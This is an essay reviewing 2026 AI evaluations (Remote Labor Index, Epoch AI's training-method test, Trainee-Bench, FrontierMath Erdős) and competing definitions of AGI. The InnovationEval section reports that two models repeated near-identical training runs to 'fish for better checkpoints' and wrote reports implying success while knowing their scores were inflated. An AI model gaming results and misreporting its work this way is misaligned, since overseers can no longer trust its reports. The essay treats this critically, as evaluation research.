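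In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra failed on nearly four-fifths of the freelance projects only weeks after answering almost all of the mathematics questions, although many of the projects would be routine for a professional in the field.

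The parts of such a project depend on each other, so an architect who moves a staircase on one floor also has to change the floor above. But Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to complete the project. These choices make the test repeatable, but they remove most of the change and hidden information that make real freelance work complex.

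The human professionals score 100 percent by definition, because each project has a successful human example, but each professional worked in their own field. Few animators could also design a building and analyse a company's data, so a score of 41.3 percent would be remarkable for one person attempting all 240 projects. The result therefore shows unusual breadth, though it is well below what a team of specialists can do.

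### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval includes more of the work researchers have to do before they have a well-defined question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on that method.

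On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. This is a small example of conflicting goals, because a change that raises the final score may not be worth the extra time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the better results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Repeating runs raises the best score because results vary by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the change being tested is useless. The models' reasoning showed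 that they knew this would inflate their scores.

The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. So the models had trouble both coming up with an idea and making a known idea work, which takes persistence and judgement about why an experiment failed.

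The test involves only one invention, which was successful. Nobody has measured how often a human team with the same 3,000 hours would do as well, and many teams would presumably fail. The misleading reports are stronger evidence of a weakness, because a solver that mistakes luck for progress will have trouble with any problem that gives noisy feedback.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a broader experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than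 half of their budget for using AI models. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but this can't explain the unspent money.

### A simulated first day at work

Trainee-Bench resembles a psychologist's microworld more closely than the other tests do. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) place an AI agent in a simulated company as a new trainee. The agent has two to six tasks, such as checking transactions, planning an advertising campaign or attending meetings. New work may arrive during a meeting, and deadlines compete. The instructions leave out essential facts, so the agent must search files or ask simulated colleagues for them.

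GLM-5, the best of ten models, completed 45 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 37 percent of the easy tasks but only 8 percent of the hard ones, which hide more information and take more steps. Some models did worse when given more tasks at once. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 50 percent with two tasks to 36 percent with six, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 stayed at about 20 percent.

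Fu and colleagues also tested learning. An agent built on the older model GPT-4o worked for a day, received feedback on its mistakes, and did the same kinds of task the next day with new details. Its average score for completed steps fell from .42 to .36, whereas people usually improve when they repeat the same kind of task. The agent improved slightly on hard tasks but got worse on easy ones, partly because its notes included warnings about mistakes that no longer mattered.

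Hints from people helped far more, raising GPT-4o's score on some of the hard tasks from .24 to .83. The model could evidently do much of the work once someone told it what to look for. But the hints included key insights, so the people who gave them may have already solved the most complex part of the problem.

Trainee-Bench has no human scores, so nobody knows how well a real trainee would do. The models it tested are also well behind those of late 2026. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024, and the progress on freelance projects suggests that newer agents would score much higher. The results are useful mainly for showing which parts of the job the agents struggled with, especially finding information they hadn't been given.

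### Keeping a long solution on course

A system that can prove a theorem may still fail at office tasks. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, Cai, Wang and colleagues argue that many failures come from poor control of the process rather than weak reasoning. The model suggests a sensible next step but doesn't notice that an earlier step was wrong, so later steps build on the mistake.

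They illustrate this with an equation for how an error develops from one step to the next. In its simplest form,

next error = k × current error + new error

If the solver makes no new errors, an early mistake grows about 38-fold in 20 steps when k is 1.2 and shrinks to about 1 percent of its original size when k is 0.8. Checking intermediate results reduces new errors, and returning to an earlier point limits the damage from old ones. Cai and colleagues present the equation as a way of thinking about failures, and don't claim to have measured k in any model.

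More attempts don't always help, because they can all share the same error. Suppose a false assumption makes all of an agent's estimates of a project's cost $3,000 too low, and the estimates also have independent random errors with a standard deviation of $4,000. Averaging 16 estimates reduces that standard deviation to $1,000, but the $3,000 error remains. To correct it, the agent needs to find the false assumption, which further estimates based on it won't reveal.

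This diagnosis fits the research agents that never changed course. It also resembles the finding from Lohhausen that doing well as mayor depended on self-control as well as reasoning. But Cai and colleagues use "complex problem solving" more loosely than psychologists do. They include any problem that requires the solver to keep track of intermediate results, respect constraints and cope with uncertainty and incomplete information. The problem needn't have conflicting goals or change on its own, so a long mathematical proof could qualify.

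They expect progress from systems that surround a language model with memory, tools and separate checks. If such a system solves complex problems, the capacity belongs to the whole system and not necessarily to the model inside it. People rely on notebooks, colleagues and calculators to solve problems in much the same way.

### What success reveals about the method

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the psychologist Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that test results can't establish general intelligence. A system with general intelligence would pass a test, but so might one that had memorised the answers or used a trick that works only on that test. Inferring general intelligence from a pass is therefore the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares it to inferring who took some cookies from the fact that they are missing.

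Roitblat also argues that people do most of the intelligent work, because they choose the problem, the training data, the network's design and the measure of success, and leave the machine to adjust numbers. He calls the machine's dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and compares it to driving nearly all of a marathon route and walking the last few feet.

Some recent results show that his point about method matters in practice. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded every time. On a new version of the test that used only flaws from June to August 2026, it succeeded 39 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but familiarity with the old ones probably explains part of the difference. QbitAI quotes Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved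 Tier 4 mathematics problem, as saying that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. A test that checks only the final answer can't distinguish between these approaches.

A single success can still be evidence for a general method without proving it. Suppose a model would answer a new question correctly 60 percent of the time if it used a general method and 10 percent of the time if it relied on memorised answers. Someone who began undecided between the two should favour the general method by 6 to 1 after one success, and by 216 to 1 after three independent successes. Roitblat could reply that a trick might work on every new question of one kind. Chen gives the example of a program trained on loan applications from Japanese men aged 25 to 40, which does little better than guess when a 50-year-old American applies. The remedy is to test many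 different kinds of problem, which the definition already requires.

The definition describes a capacity, so how a system solves problems matters less than Roitblat thinks. A system that could solve every kind of complex problem using a trick would still have general intelligence.

Roitblat's prediction about insight problems has failed. Insight problems, such as the chessboard with two missing corners, become easy once someone sees them in the right way. He wrote that current models could repeat insights from the web but couldn't solve such a problem if nobody knew the answer. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 on questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to answer, such as how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. The model found the solutions using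 about $2,000 of computing at commercial prices.

However, people chose those questions, and OpenAI had also tried others without success. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that announcements like this leave out the success rate and that mathematicians may have guided the work. They selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and had five models work on them without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other models solved none. Even this low rate contradicts the claim that models can only repeat known insights.

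The objection about human help is harder to assess because people also inherit most of what they use. They evolved eyes and a brain that learns, and they learn algebra from teachers. A student can be intelligent while using notation that someone else invented. But the objection applies to a score when a person has done the part of the task that the test is supposed to measure. It is a fair criticism of Trainee-Bench with hints, and of treating a Tier 4 score as evidence that AI can choose research problems. Models did badly on InnovationEval, which left much more of the work to them.

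### Verdicts under other definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It starts from the modern form of Carroll's hierarchy and divides intelligence into ten abilities, including general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

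Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting abilities equally treats intelligence as a checklist. A system that can't retain anything new loses only 10 points, although this would handicap it at almost everything that takes more than a day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average, because high scores can hide a serious gap. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's score would then be 0, because one of its abilities is at zero. But if it could store even 1 percent of what an adult can, its score would jump to about 39, so this method is too sensitive to a tiny change.

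A system's score also depends on which abilities a measure includes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory domains from an earlier list of human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensing and movement half the weight in its own measure of generality, so a purely digital system with perfect scores for everything else would get only 0.5. The choice of weights therefore depends on whether one thinks intelligence needs a body, and no test result can settle that disagreement.

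An advantage of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that nobody can change it to suit a new model, because psychologists had already established the list of abilities. But the paper also notes that covering ten abilities isn't the same as coping with new situations. Nor is it the same as solving complex problems. Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score of 57 in the same month that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5 percent. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a system can evidently have many of the abilities that problem solving requires and still be unable to combine them over a long project.

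Chollet's definition gives a more favourable result. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. He considers this effectively equal to human performance on the test. Chollet's definition emphasises such efficiency in unfamiliar environments, though the test's environments are far smaller than a company or a town. The trainee that got worse after a day's experience would do badly by Wang's definition, which requires adaptation.

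### Whether today's AI is generally intelligent

The four San Diego scholars, who separate what intelligence requires from what evolution gave humans, argue that current AI already has general intelligence. The freelance results partly support this view, since one system can now do acceptable work in many professions. Others think AI's abilities are still too uneven to qualify. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical article on a company blog, points out that the model ranks fourth on one overall index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, in OpenAI's own tables. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds the model ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in programming.

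Unevenness alone is a weak objection because people are uneven too, and a model that ranks last among a few leading models may still answer factual questions better than almost any person. Failures on open-ended work are more serious because they involve the hidden information and uncertain feedback that distinguish complex problems from difficult ones. Even if a system can prove many theorems, it lacks something the definition requires if it can't detect when its plan needs to change.

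But these failures don't show that AI is less intelligent than ordinary people. The research tests compared agents with specialists who had already succeeded, and most adults couldn't invent a training method or write a publishable paper about AI. To compare AI with people in general, researchers would need to give both the same complex problems, with the same time, information and tools. People might not do very well, since many participants in the Lohhausen study ran their simulated town badly.
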